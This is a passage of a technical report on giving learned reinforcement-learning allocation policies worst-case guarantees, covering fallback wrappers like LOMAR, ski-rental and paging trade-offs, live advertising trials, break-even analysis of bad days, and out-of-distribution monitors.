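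| Reinforcement learning alone | 5.819 | 0.604 | 32.938 | 0.576 |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.4 | 5.573 | 0.598 | 37.030 | 0.707 |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.8 | 5.110 | 0.521 | 39.385 | 0.794 |
| Greedy | 4.508 | 0.432 | 40.830 | 0.824 |

On instances of the familiar size, the learned policy was better than greedy in both respects, so LOMAR only reduced its reward; with ρ = 0.4, the average fell by 4%. On the larger instances, the policy alone earned 19% less than greedy. LOMAR cut that loss to 9% with ρ = 0.4 and to 4% with ρ = 0.8.

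The policies inside LOMAR were trained with the wrapper in place. Adding the wrapper to a finished policy gives the same guarantee, but with ρ = 0.4 that policy earned only 33.580 on the larger instances, compared with 37.030 for LOMAR. Training with the wrapper is difficult at first because an untrained network's decisions almost always fail the test. The expert then makes nearly every decision, so the rewards don't reflect the network's own choices. Li and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test during training with a probability of following the policy. This probability is 1/2 when a decision only just passes and rises with the margin.

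### The expert and the maximum reward

LOMAR's guarantee is relative to the expert. If the expert has a competitive ratio of c, LOMAR's is ρ × c. The greedy rule's ratio is 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17, when all weights lie between 1 and 5, so with greedy as the expert and ρ = 0.4, LOMAR guarantees a ratio of about 0.07. That is far below any ratio in the tables above and too low for an operator who needs half of the optimum on every instance.

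Choosing the expert with the strongest proven guarantee does not necessarily help. Li and colleagues also tried an expert that skips roughly the first 37% of arrivals and has the best possible ratio when requests arrive in random order. On the MovieLens test set, where the order was not random, its worst ratio was lower than greedy's. An operator should therefore test a candidate expert as thoroughly as the policy.

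The guarantee also requires a correct maximum reward. If LOMAR assumes a maximum of 10 and accepts a view worth 6, and a view worth 40 then arrives, the expert earns 40 and LOMAR has 15% of that instead of the promised 50%. An operator who does not know the maximum can set it to infinity. The guarantee then still holds, but LOMAR never uses more of any advertiser's room than the expert has used, so the policy can no longer accept a good view that the expert would pass up.

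With free disposal, where a better view can replace an earlier one, LOMAR uses a different reserve that does not involve the maximum. Suppose the advertiser has room for one view, and the policy holds a view worth 6 while the expert holds one worth 2. If a later view worth 10 replaced both, the expert would catch up by 4. That is the most it could catch up, so the reserve is 4. An operator whose customers accept free disposal can therefore give the policy more freedom while keeping the same guarantee.

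### Consistency and robustness in ski rental

LOMAR's bound protects the operator when the policy is bad. Li and colleagues leave open how much LOMAR can lose compared with the policy when the policy is good. *Learning-augmented algorithms* receive a prediction that may be wrong. Research on them tries to bound both losses, using consistency (the ratio when the prediction is correct) and robustness (the ratio for any prediction). In ski rental, the ratio compares costs, so lower is better.

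Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs b. The skier receives a forecast of the trip's length and chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024), first published in 2018, gives this rule:

- If the forecast is b days or more, buy at the start of day λb.
- If the forecast is shorter, buy at the start of day b/λ.

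The rule rounds both days up. It has a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness of 1 + 1/λ. Without a forecast, the best deterministic rule has a competitive ratio of 2.

| λ | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| close to 0 | close to 1 | no bound |

For example, let b = 100 and λ = 0.1. If the forecast is long, the skier buys on day 10, after paying 9 in rent, for a total of 109. If the trip is long, the best possible cost is 100, so the ratio is 1.09. If the trip instead ends on day 10, renting throughout would have cost 10, so the ratio is 10.9. If the forecast is short, the skier buys on day 1,000. On a trip that lasts at least that long, the total is 1,099 and the ratio is 10.99.

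A skier who fully trusts the forecast never buys skis when it predicts a short trip. If the trip turns out to be long, the skier's cost grows every day while the optimal cost stays at 100, so the ratio between them has no upper bound. A learned policy without a fallback also has no bound on this ratio.

No deterministic rule offers a better trade-off when b is large. Suppose the forecast is a very long trip. A rule with a consistency of 1 + λ may spend at most (1 + λ)b if the forecast is correct, so it must buy after at most λb days of renting. If the trip ends on the day of purchase, the skier has paid about b + λb for a trip that would have cost about λb to rent, a ratio of about 1 + 1/λ.

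Rules that choose the purchase day at random do somewhat better, with a consistency of about 1.27 instead of 1.5 and a robustness of about 2.54 instead of 3. Wei and Zhang prove in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) that randomized rules also face a trade-off between the two.

### Advice about the best offer

In the one-unit sale, where offers lie between 1 and 100, the advice could be a forecast of the day's best offer. Suppose the seller insists on at least half of the best offer whenever the forecast is correct. If the forecast is 100, the seller cannot accept anything below 50, because an offer of 100 may still come. If the best offer turns out to be 49.99, the seller is left with 1, about 0.02 of the best offer.

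More generally, for rewards scored between 0 and 1, consistency multiplied by robustness cannot exceed L/U, which is 0.01 here. Sun and co-authors proved this limit, and *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) restates it with the ratios inverted. The reservation price of 10 has a consistency and robustness of 0.1 each. Full trust raises consistency to 1 but lowers robustness to 0.01, the same robustness the seller could get by refusing every offer.

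Neither number measures what happens when a forecast is only slightly wrong. If the seller sets the reservation price at a forecast of 40 and the best offer is 39.90, the seller ends up with 1. The learned rule failed in the same way when it refused 89. An operator should therefore ask for a third guarantee that weakens gradually as the error grows. The ski-rental rule has such a guarantee, because its ratio is also at most 1 + λ plus a term proportional to the error. Li, Christianson and Li also design rules that tolerate errors up to a chosen size.

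Their main improvement is to adjust the rule to each forecast. With b = 100 and λ = 0.1 again, a skier who follows the standard rule after a short forecast doesn't buy until day 1,000, and the ratio can reach almost 11. Buying on day 100 costs the same if the forecast is correct, because the trip ends before then, and it limits the ratio to 2. If the forecast is 105 days, the skier can rent through day 105 and buy on day 106. The ratio is then 1.05 if the forecast is correct and at most 2.05 if it is not, compared with 1.09 and 10.9 for buying on day 10.

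A wrapper that meets its published bound may therefore still give up protection needlessly for some forecasts. Extending this method to problems with many linked decisions, such as allocation, would be harder. Li, Christianson and Li expect it to require further assumptions, for example that the algorithm's actions have little effect on later predictions.

### Learning only among rules with a bound

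An operator can also avoid overrides by training only among rules that each have an acceptable bound, as the seller who chose among reservation prices from 10 to 25 did. Zeynali, Sun and colleagues (2020) develop this approach for larger problems in *Data-driven Competitive Algorithms for Online Knapsack and Set Cover*. They first decide how much worse the worst case may be than the best known algorithm's, then find the rules within that limit and pick the one that did best on past data.

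In ski rental, when buying skis costs as much as 100 days of renting, any rule that buys after 34 to 300 days of renting costs at most four times the optimum, twice the ratio of the best deterministic rule. An operator whose past trips were mostly shorter than 200 days could buy after 200 days, and so rent throughout on most trips and still keep the fourfold bound.

The online knapsack problem, in which each item has a value and a weight, is closer to an allocation problem. In general, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded ratio of the optimal value to the value it obtains. Zeynali and colleagues therefore assume that each item is small compared with the capacity and that its value per unit of weight lies between known limits L and U. The best possible ratio is then ln(U/L) + 1, or about 4.0 when U is 20 times L.

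The rule that achieves this ratio sets a minimum value per unit of weight and raises it as the knapsack fills. With U/L = 20, it admits everything until about a quarter of the capacity is full, then raises the minimum exponentially up to U. Zeynali and colleagues use past data to choose a parameter α, which controls how steeply the minimum rises and equals 1 in the original rule.

| α | Behaviour after the first quarter | Guaranteed ratio (lower is better) |
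|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minimum rises slowly, so more early items get in | 10.1 |
| 1 | Original rule | 4.0 |
| 2 | Minimum rises quickly, holding capacity for later | 7.6 |

So an operator who can accept a ratio of 8 could try α = 2 but not α = 0.5. In a case study with two months of data from an electric-vehicle charging station, learning within such a class improved performance by 13.7% over the rule with the best worst case, but did worse than that rule on 3% of instances.

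This approach needs no simulated expert and no switching, but it has far fewer rules to choose from. A single number cannot represent a pattern such as "the third advertiser receives heavy edges in the evening", which a neural network might learn. The method suits operators who understand their problem well enough to write down a good family of rules, and they may not need a neural network.

### Limiting how often the algorithm follows a prediction

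*Paging* is the problem of deciding which page to remove from a full cache when the system needs a page that is not there. The goal is to minimize the number of these misses. With perfect knowledge of future requests, the best choice is to remove the page whose next use is furthest away. An algorithm that applies this rule to predicted times is optimal if the predictions are correct, but can be arbitrarily bad if they are not. Without predictions, the best competitive ratio for a randomized algorithm is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k for a cache of k pages, or about 3.4 for 16 pages.

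*Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that achieves this ratio plus a small constant, while remaining optimal under perfect predictions. The algorithm has a budget for following predictions on misses that a better choice might have avoided. The budget resets to a small number after each miss that even the offline optimum could not have avoided. The algorithm gets another use of the predictions if it goes long enough without a miss that the hand-designed baseline would, on average, have had at least one. When the budget runs out, the algorithm uses the baseline's priorities to choose which page to remove.

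Their proof gives a ratio of about 5.4 for 16 pages and the smallest starting budget they tested. LMarker, an earlier algorithm with a similar purpose, guarantees about 10.8. Both figures exclude a number of extra misses that does not grow with the length of the sequence.

On standard processor traces, blindly following one simple predictor caused, on average, 1.404 times as many cache misses as the optimum, and the baseline alone caused 1.396 times as many. The combined algorithm lowered this ratio to 1.249. With a better predictor, the ratio was 1.261 under blind trust and 1.220 with the combined algorithm. A guarantee therefore need not lower average performance, because a fallback can also correct ordinary mistakes. These predictors estimate how often each page recurs and do not use reinforcement learning.

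### Replenished capacity and value estimates

Yang and colleagues also combine their hand-designed algorithm for capacity that refills with a learned policy. The resulting algorithm, LA-OACP, holds back a reserve for what the expert might still earn, as LOMAR does. Its decisions are amounts rather than choices of advertiser, so it can choose a value between the expert's and the policy's. At each step it works out which amounts preserve the worst-case guarantee and picks one close to the learned policy's. If the policy would use 8 units of energy, the expert would use 3, and any amount up to 5 is safe, LA-OACP can use 5.

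Yang and colleagues prove that LA-OACP keeps its guaranteed minimum relative to the expert even if the predictions are arbitrarily wrong, and that it can earn more than the expert on average if the predictor is properly trained. The guarantee against the offline optimum still holds only in the limit of long sequences.

A wrapper can also use more information from the policy than its chosen action. Many reinforcement-learning methods train a network to estimate the total future reward of each available action. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (2023) studies such estimates in Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. It finds that an algorithm with access to these estimates can perform better than one given only the recommended action. The estimates indicate how much reward would be lost by choosing a different action, so the wrapper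 can override the policy in decisions that matter little, which leaves it more room to follow the policy in the others. However, the estimates come from the same training as the policy and may be just as wrong in unfamiliar states.

### Problems without a ready-made fallback

In many problems, such as matching without free disposal and the general knapsack problem, no expert has a useful competitive ratio. A wrapper cannot provide a bound against the offline optimum that no algorithm can achieve.

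Switching to the expert, even a good one, may be difficult or use substantial resources. The policy may have filled the real servers while the expert's simulated ones are still free. LOMAR's reserve handles this when assignments use up capacity permanently and when free disposal is allowed. Servers that become free again after an unknown time need another reserve and a proof that it is large enough. In paging, Zhao and colleagues note, moving from one cache's contents to another's can itself be resource-intensive.

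The simulation also assumes that the expert would have received the same requests. This is true for recorded traffic, and probably for most page views. It fails if customers respond to the decisions, since a buyer the policy refused might return with a different offer. LOMAR's inequality would still hold for the requests that arrived, but the expert's simulated total would no longer show what the expert would have earned.

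If the requests do not react to the algorithm's decisions, a guarantee relative to the expert can be useful even when the expert's own ratio is 0. If the expert is the rule already in use and ρ is 0.9, the operator can promise that the new system will earn at least 90% of what the old one would have earned on the same requests. An operator who already knows the old system's weaknesses may find that promise more useful than a guarantee of a small fraction of an unattainable optimum.

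## Deciding whether to use a policy without a guarantee

Using a fallback algorithm usually lowers average reward, as it did for LOMAR on the film data, and some problems have no expert algorithm with a useful worst-case bound. An operator may therefore have to decide whether a good average reward justifies using a policy whose worst case is unknown.

### The case for judging by averages

In the one-unit sale, the reservation price of 10 costs the seller far more than the failure it prevents. Under training conditions, it earns 69.11 less per day than the learned rule, which loses 19 on one day in 100. A seller who trades every day can easily afford that loss.

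Sun, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions*, call classic online algorithms overly pessimistic because worst-case instances rarely occur. Du and colleagues, who trained a pricing policy against an adversary, also accept that worst cases are rare in practice. Neither paper supports this with a measurement of how often worst cases occur.

Devanur and colleagues object that worst-case analysis rules out results achievable in ordinary conditions, such as their own near-optimal ratios for AdWords when requests come from one fixed distribution. But they warn against designing for a single known distribution, because an error in that distribution can make the algorithm do badly or even exceed the available capacity.

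Many hand-written rules also lacked a useful worst-case bound when they were adopted, as demand pinning did at Microsoft. The lack of a guarantee is a poor reason to reject a learned policy if the rule it would replace has none either.

### What live trials have found

Some learned policies have also done well in live use. Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *MaRCA*, describe a system that allocates computing capacity to advertising requests at the online retailer JD.com. More computation finds better advertisements, but the servers can do only so much at once. Networks trained by reinforcement learning estimate the revenue from each possible setting, and the system chooses the setting with the highest value of

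estimated revenue − λ × computing cost

A separate controller forecasts the load and raises λ when capacity is about to run short. In a four-week trial, revenue was 16.67% higher than under fixed rules. An earlier optimization-based method gained 3.67%. JD.com then moved all its production traffic to the new system, which has since operated during several large sales events.

Other trials were shorter or less relevant. *HOBA* (2026) tested learned bidding on 5% of a platform's advertisements for a week in December 2025, and on 20% the week after. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) describes a seven-day trial and reports separately on campaigns that ended during it, because an advertiser cannot spend leftover budget once a campaign ends. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a 160-day trial in two Chinese provinces, where sales were 4.7%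 and 8.7% higher than with the existing system, but its policy ranks sales leads, which is not strictly online allocation.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that companies usually confine reinforcement learning to a narrow component and keep the surrounding system. JD.com, for example, separates the controller that protects its servers from the networks that estimate revenue. The survey also notes that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. The successful trials are therefore better evidence for using a learned component inside a system with other safeguards than for giving a policy sole control.

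### When losses arrive together

A platform can absorb small losses only if they do not all occur at once. Suppose it runs the same policy for 1,000 campaigns, and each campaign has a 1% chance of losing 10,000 on a given day. The expected total loss is 100,000 a day. If the failures are independent, the total exceeds 200,000 on fewer than one day in 500. If they all have the same cause, the platform loses nothing on 99 days out of 100 and 10 million on the other.

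A trial can easily miss failures that have a shared cause. A failure that affects one campaign in 100 at random would almost certainly occur among 4,982 campaigns, the number in the second week of the *HOBA* trial. But a failure that affects every campaign on one day a year would probably not occur in a two-week trial, however many campaigns took part.

### How many bad days would cancel the gain

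Let g be the amount by which the policy beats the current rule on an ordinary day, and l the amount by which it falls short on a bad day. The policy has the higher average as long as the share of bad days is below

g / (g + l)

In the crowdsourcing test by Li and colleagues, the learned policy earned 1.31 more than greedy on instances of the familiar size and 7.89 less on larger ones. It would earn less than greedy overall if more than 14% of instances were large. An operator can compare that threshold with the share of large instances in past records and the share expected from planned growth.

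At JD.com, a reinforcement-learning policy earned a sixth more revenue than fixed rules. Even if the policy earned nothing on bad days, one day in seven would have to be bad to cancel the gain. Four weeks without a bad day would be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that bad days make up less than about 10% of all days.

A policy with a smaller gain needs a longer trial. If the policy earns 2% more on ordinary days and loses half a day's revenue on bad ones, it breaks even when 3.8% of days are bad. The operator then needs 77 days without a bad one for the same confidence. Both calculations assume that days are independent and that later conditions resemble those of the trial.

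### Whether one bad day is bearable

A policy can pass the break-even test and still ruin its operator. Suppose it gains 1,000 on an ordinary day and loses 200,000 on one day in 1,000. The average gain is 799 a day. A firm with 50,000 in reserve would have to save its gains for 150 days to cover a bad day, and the chance of a bad day before then is 14%.

A loss that is serious for a small operator might be negligible for a large exchange. The operator should also count losses that fall on others, such as a customer whose job misses its deadline, and losses that the policy's reward doesn't include. A computing policy that overloads its servers may cost more than that day's advertising revenue.

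### Whether someone could cause it

The past frequency of bad days is a poor guide to the future if an outsider can cause them and profit. A policy that breaks even when one day in seven is bad loses overall if a buyer can trigger the failure every day. A small trial may not reveal this danger, because few people would bother to study a policy that handles 5% of the traffic.

Operators can limit each participant's influence, for example by capping requests per account. They should then judge the policy by the worst result that a participant could still profitably force.

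### Whether capacity can be recovered

If capacity cannot be recovered once it is used, the operator has to notice that the policy is failing before the capacity runs out. Suppose a seller has 100 units and receives 100 requests worth 1 each, followed by 100 requests worth 10 each. The optimum is 1,000, but a policy that accepts every request sells all its units to the first 100 and earns 100.

If the operator stops the policy after 60 requests and keeps the other 40 units for requests worth 10, total earnings are 60 + 400 = 460. In general, stopping after k requests worth 1 each earns 1,000 − 9k, so each one accepted before the switch lowers earnings by 9. After 100 requests, no units are left, so stopping the policy no longer helps.

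If the units are servers and the early jobs end before the valuable ones arrive, the same policy earns 1,100, and no one needs to stop it. This is one reason to be more willing to try an unproven policy on computing capacity than on seasonal stock.

Revenue is a poor warning signal in this example. A simple rule that keeps 50 units for requests worth 10 would earn 550 in total, but after 100 requests it has earned only 50, while the policy has earned 100. The policy does not fall behind until request 106, by which time it has no units left.

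A test that also includes the remaining capacity triggers much sooner. With this simple rule as the expert, ρ = 0.8 and a maximum value of 10, LOMAR would let the policy accept only one more low-value request than the expert. The policy would then earn 51 + 490 = 541.

### Monitors that switch to a simple rule

Where no such test is available, an operator can monitor whether conditions still resemble those the policy was trained on. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) applies this approach to Pensieve, the video-streaming policy that lost its lead over buffer-based control in the Puffer trial. When the monitor detects a problem, the system switches to the simpler buffer-based control.

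The study compared three monitors. The first checks whether recent connection speeds resemble those in the training data, and switches after three unfamiliar readings in a row. The other two each use five networks that differ only in their random starting parameters, and switch when the networks disagree in an unstable way. In one, the networks are five complete policies, which may disagree about the next action. In the other, they each estimate a single policy's future reward.

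Rotman and colleagues used two sets of recorded mobile connections and four artificial sets. When training and test data came from the same set, Pensieve beat buffer-based control all six times. The monitored versions performed between the two because false alarms sometimes switched Pensieve off. Across the 30 combinations in which training and test data came from different sets, Pensieve usually did worse than buffer-based control, and sometimes worse than choosing the video quality at random.

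| Monitor | Result on the 30 shifted combinations |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar connection speeds | Highest minimum and highest mean of the three |
| Disagreement about future reward | Highest maximum |
| Disagreement about the next action | Mean still below random choice |

All three monitors raised Pensieve's minimum, mean and median scores. Rotman and colleagues suggest that monitoring disagreement between policies worked worst because training can produce several good policies that act differently even in familiar conditions. The alarm therefore had to allow a lot of disagreement before going off. The monitor of connection speeds was also by far the quickest to train, taking under eight seconds, while each extra policy took about eight hours.

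Later work extends the idea. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) presents a monitor for any reinforcement-learning policy with discrete states and actions. The monitor was tested in a simulation of network defence, not on allocation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends monitoring over several time spans, with short ones to catch sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and long ones to catch slow drift.

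The operator has to choose how sensitive the monitor is. Suppose the policy gains 20 on ordinary days and loses 500 on bad ones, which make up 1% of days. A monitor that catches 80% of bad days in time prevents an average loss of 4 a day. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days, it gives up gains of about 1 a day. At a false-alarm rate of about 20%, the gains given up would equal the losses prevented.

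None of these monitors guarantees performance, because a policy can still do badly on an input that resembles its training data. In the one-unit sale, an offer of 89 is almost the same as the usual 90, but the learned rule rejects it. The bad inputs that Alizadeh and colleagues found for LLMCoSolver all lay within a set distance of its training data, so a monitor using the same distance measure and limit would have passed all of them.

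Blocking unfamiliar inputs can still help, since Teal's largest known gap was far smaller within its training limits than outside them. Alizadeh and colleagues also suggest predicting which of several available systems would do best on each new input, using what their search program has learned, but they leave this to future work. This would address the problem more directly, since it would look for signs of failure instead of unfamiliarity.

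### Guarantees over a set of plausible distributions

An operator who can say how often a forecast is right can get a guarantee between the average and the worst case. Sun and colleagues define the *distributionally robust competitive ratio* as the expected ratio under the worst distribution that is compatible with the forecast. Let δ be the highest probability that the forecast is wrong, η the algorithm's consistency and γ its robustness. Then

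distributionally robust competitive ratio = (1 − δ) × η + δ × γ

The worst distribution puts probability δ on the worst instance of all, and the rest on the worst instance that matches the forecast.

For the ski-rental rule described earlier, η is 1 + λ and γ is 1 + 1/λ, and lower ratios are better. If the forecast is wrong at most 10% of the time, the best λ is 1/3. The expected ratio is then at most 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 2 for the best deterministic rule without a forecast. If the forecast is for a trip too short to justify buying, renting until the total rent equals the purchase price and then buying lowers the bound to 1.1.

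*Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio* (Yoshinaga and Kawase, 2026) proves that the best attainable ratio improves faster at higher accuracy. The simple rule above shows the same pattern. Raising accuracy from 50% to 55% lowers its bound only from 2 to 1.99, while raising it from 90% to 95% lowers the bound from 1.60 to 1.44. The paper also gives a method for finding the lowest accuracy at which a forecast of the trip's length helps at all. An operator could use this method before paying for a forecast.

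For rewards, the result depends heavily on which quantity is the ratio's numerator. Suppose a forecast puts the day's best offer between 80 and 100 and is right at least 90% of the time. The table compares three reservation prices for the one-unit sale.

| Reservation price | Lowest expected value of earnings ÷ best offer | Highest expected value of best offer ÷ earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 10 |
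| 30 | 0.27 | 6.0 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 9.1 |

A reservation price of 80 does better in the middle column, while 30 does better in the last column, which follows the convention of Sun and colleagues. On a day when the forecast is wrong and the best offer is just below 80, a seller with a reservation price of 80 is left with 1. That day counts as almost 0 in the middle column, which is only slightly worse than 0.1. In the last column it counts as almost 80 and dominates the average. An operator who finds bad days hard to bear should therefore use the measure in the last column.

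The guarantee requires a reliable value of δ. *Conformal prediction* can supply one from the errors of past forecasts. For example, with 99 past errors, an interval that extends by the 95th smallest error on each side of the new forecast has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value. This holds only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the past and new days is equally likely. A trend in demand breaks this condition, and so does a participant who changes behaviour after studying the policy.

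The operator also needs proven values for η and γ, which training a network does not provide. A fallback algorithm can provide γ. Without one, a policy whose cost can be arbitrarily many times the optimum has no finite ratio on this measure unless the forecast is never wrong. Even with all three numbers, the guarantee covers only the expected ratio, so the ratio on a single day can be as high as γ.

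### Guarantees that hold inside a forecast's range

Another kind of guarantee covers every instance that stays within a forecast's stated range. Johnson, Lechowicz and Hajiesmaili (2025), in *Signal-Aware Workload Shifting Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictors*, call this *UQ-robustness* (UQ means uncertainty quantification). They study an operator who must finish a fixed amount of computing before a deadline and wants to run it when electricity is cheap or clean. A forecast gives a likely price and a range for each time step.

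UQ-Advice, which does not use reinforcement learning, estimates how much the best schedule could change if prices moved within their ranges. If the schedule would stay nearly the same, the algorithm mostly follows the forecast, even if the prices are uncertain. If the schedule could change a lot, it relies more on a hand-designed algorithm with a competitive ratio. The guaranteed cost ratio is 1 when uncertainty about the schedule is low, and rises gradually as that uncertainty grows. In tests on recorded carbon and price data, UQ-Advice improved on earlier methods by up to 12.6% on average and up to 26.15% at the 95th percentile.

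The guarantee requires known limits on prices, a known deadline and moderate costs for changing the rate of work. It also requires every price in the sequence to stay within its range. If each hourly range is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all 24 prices stay within their ranges on only 29% of days. To be 95% sure of the whole day without assuming independence, the operator needs hourly ranges that are right about 99.8% of the time. These ranges are wider, which weakens the guarantee. On days when a price leaves its range, only the algorithm's ordinary robustness bound applies.
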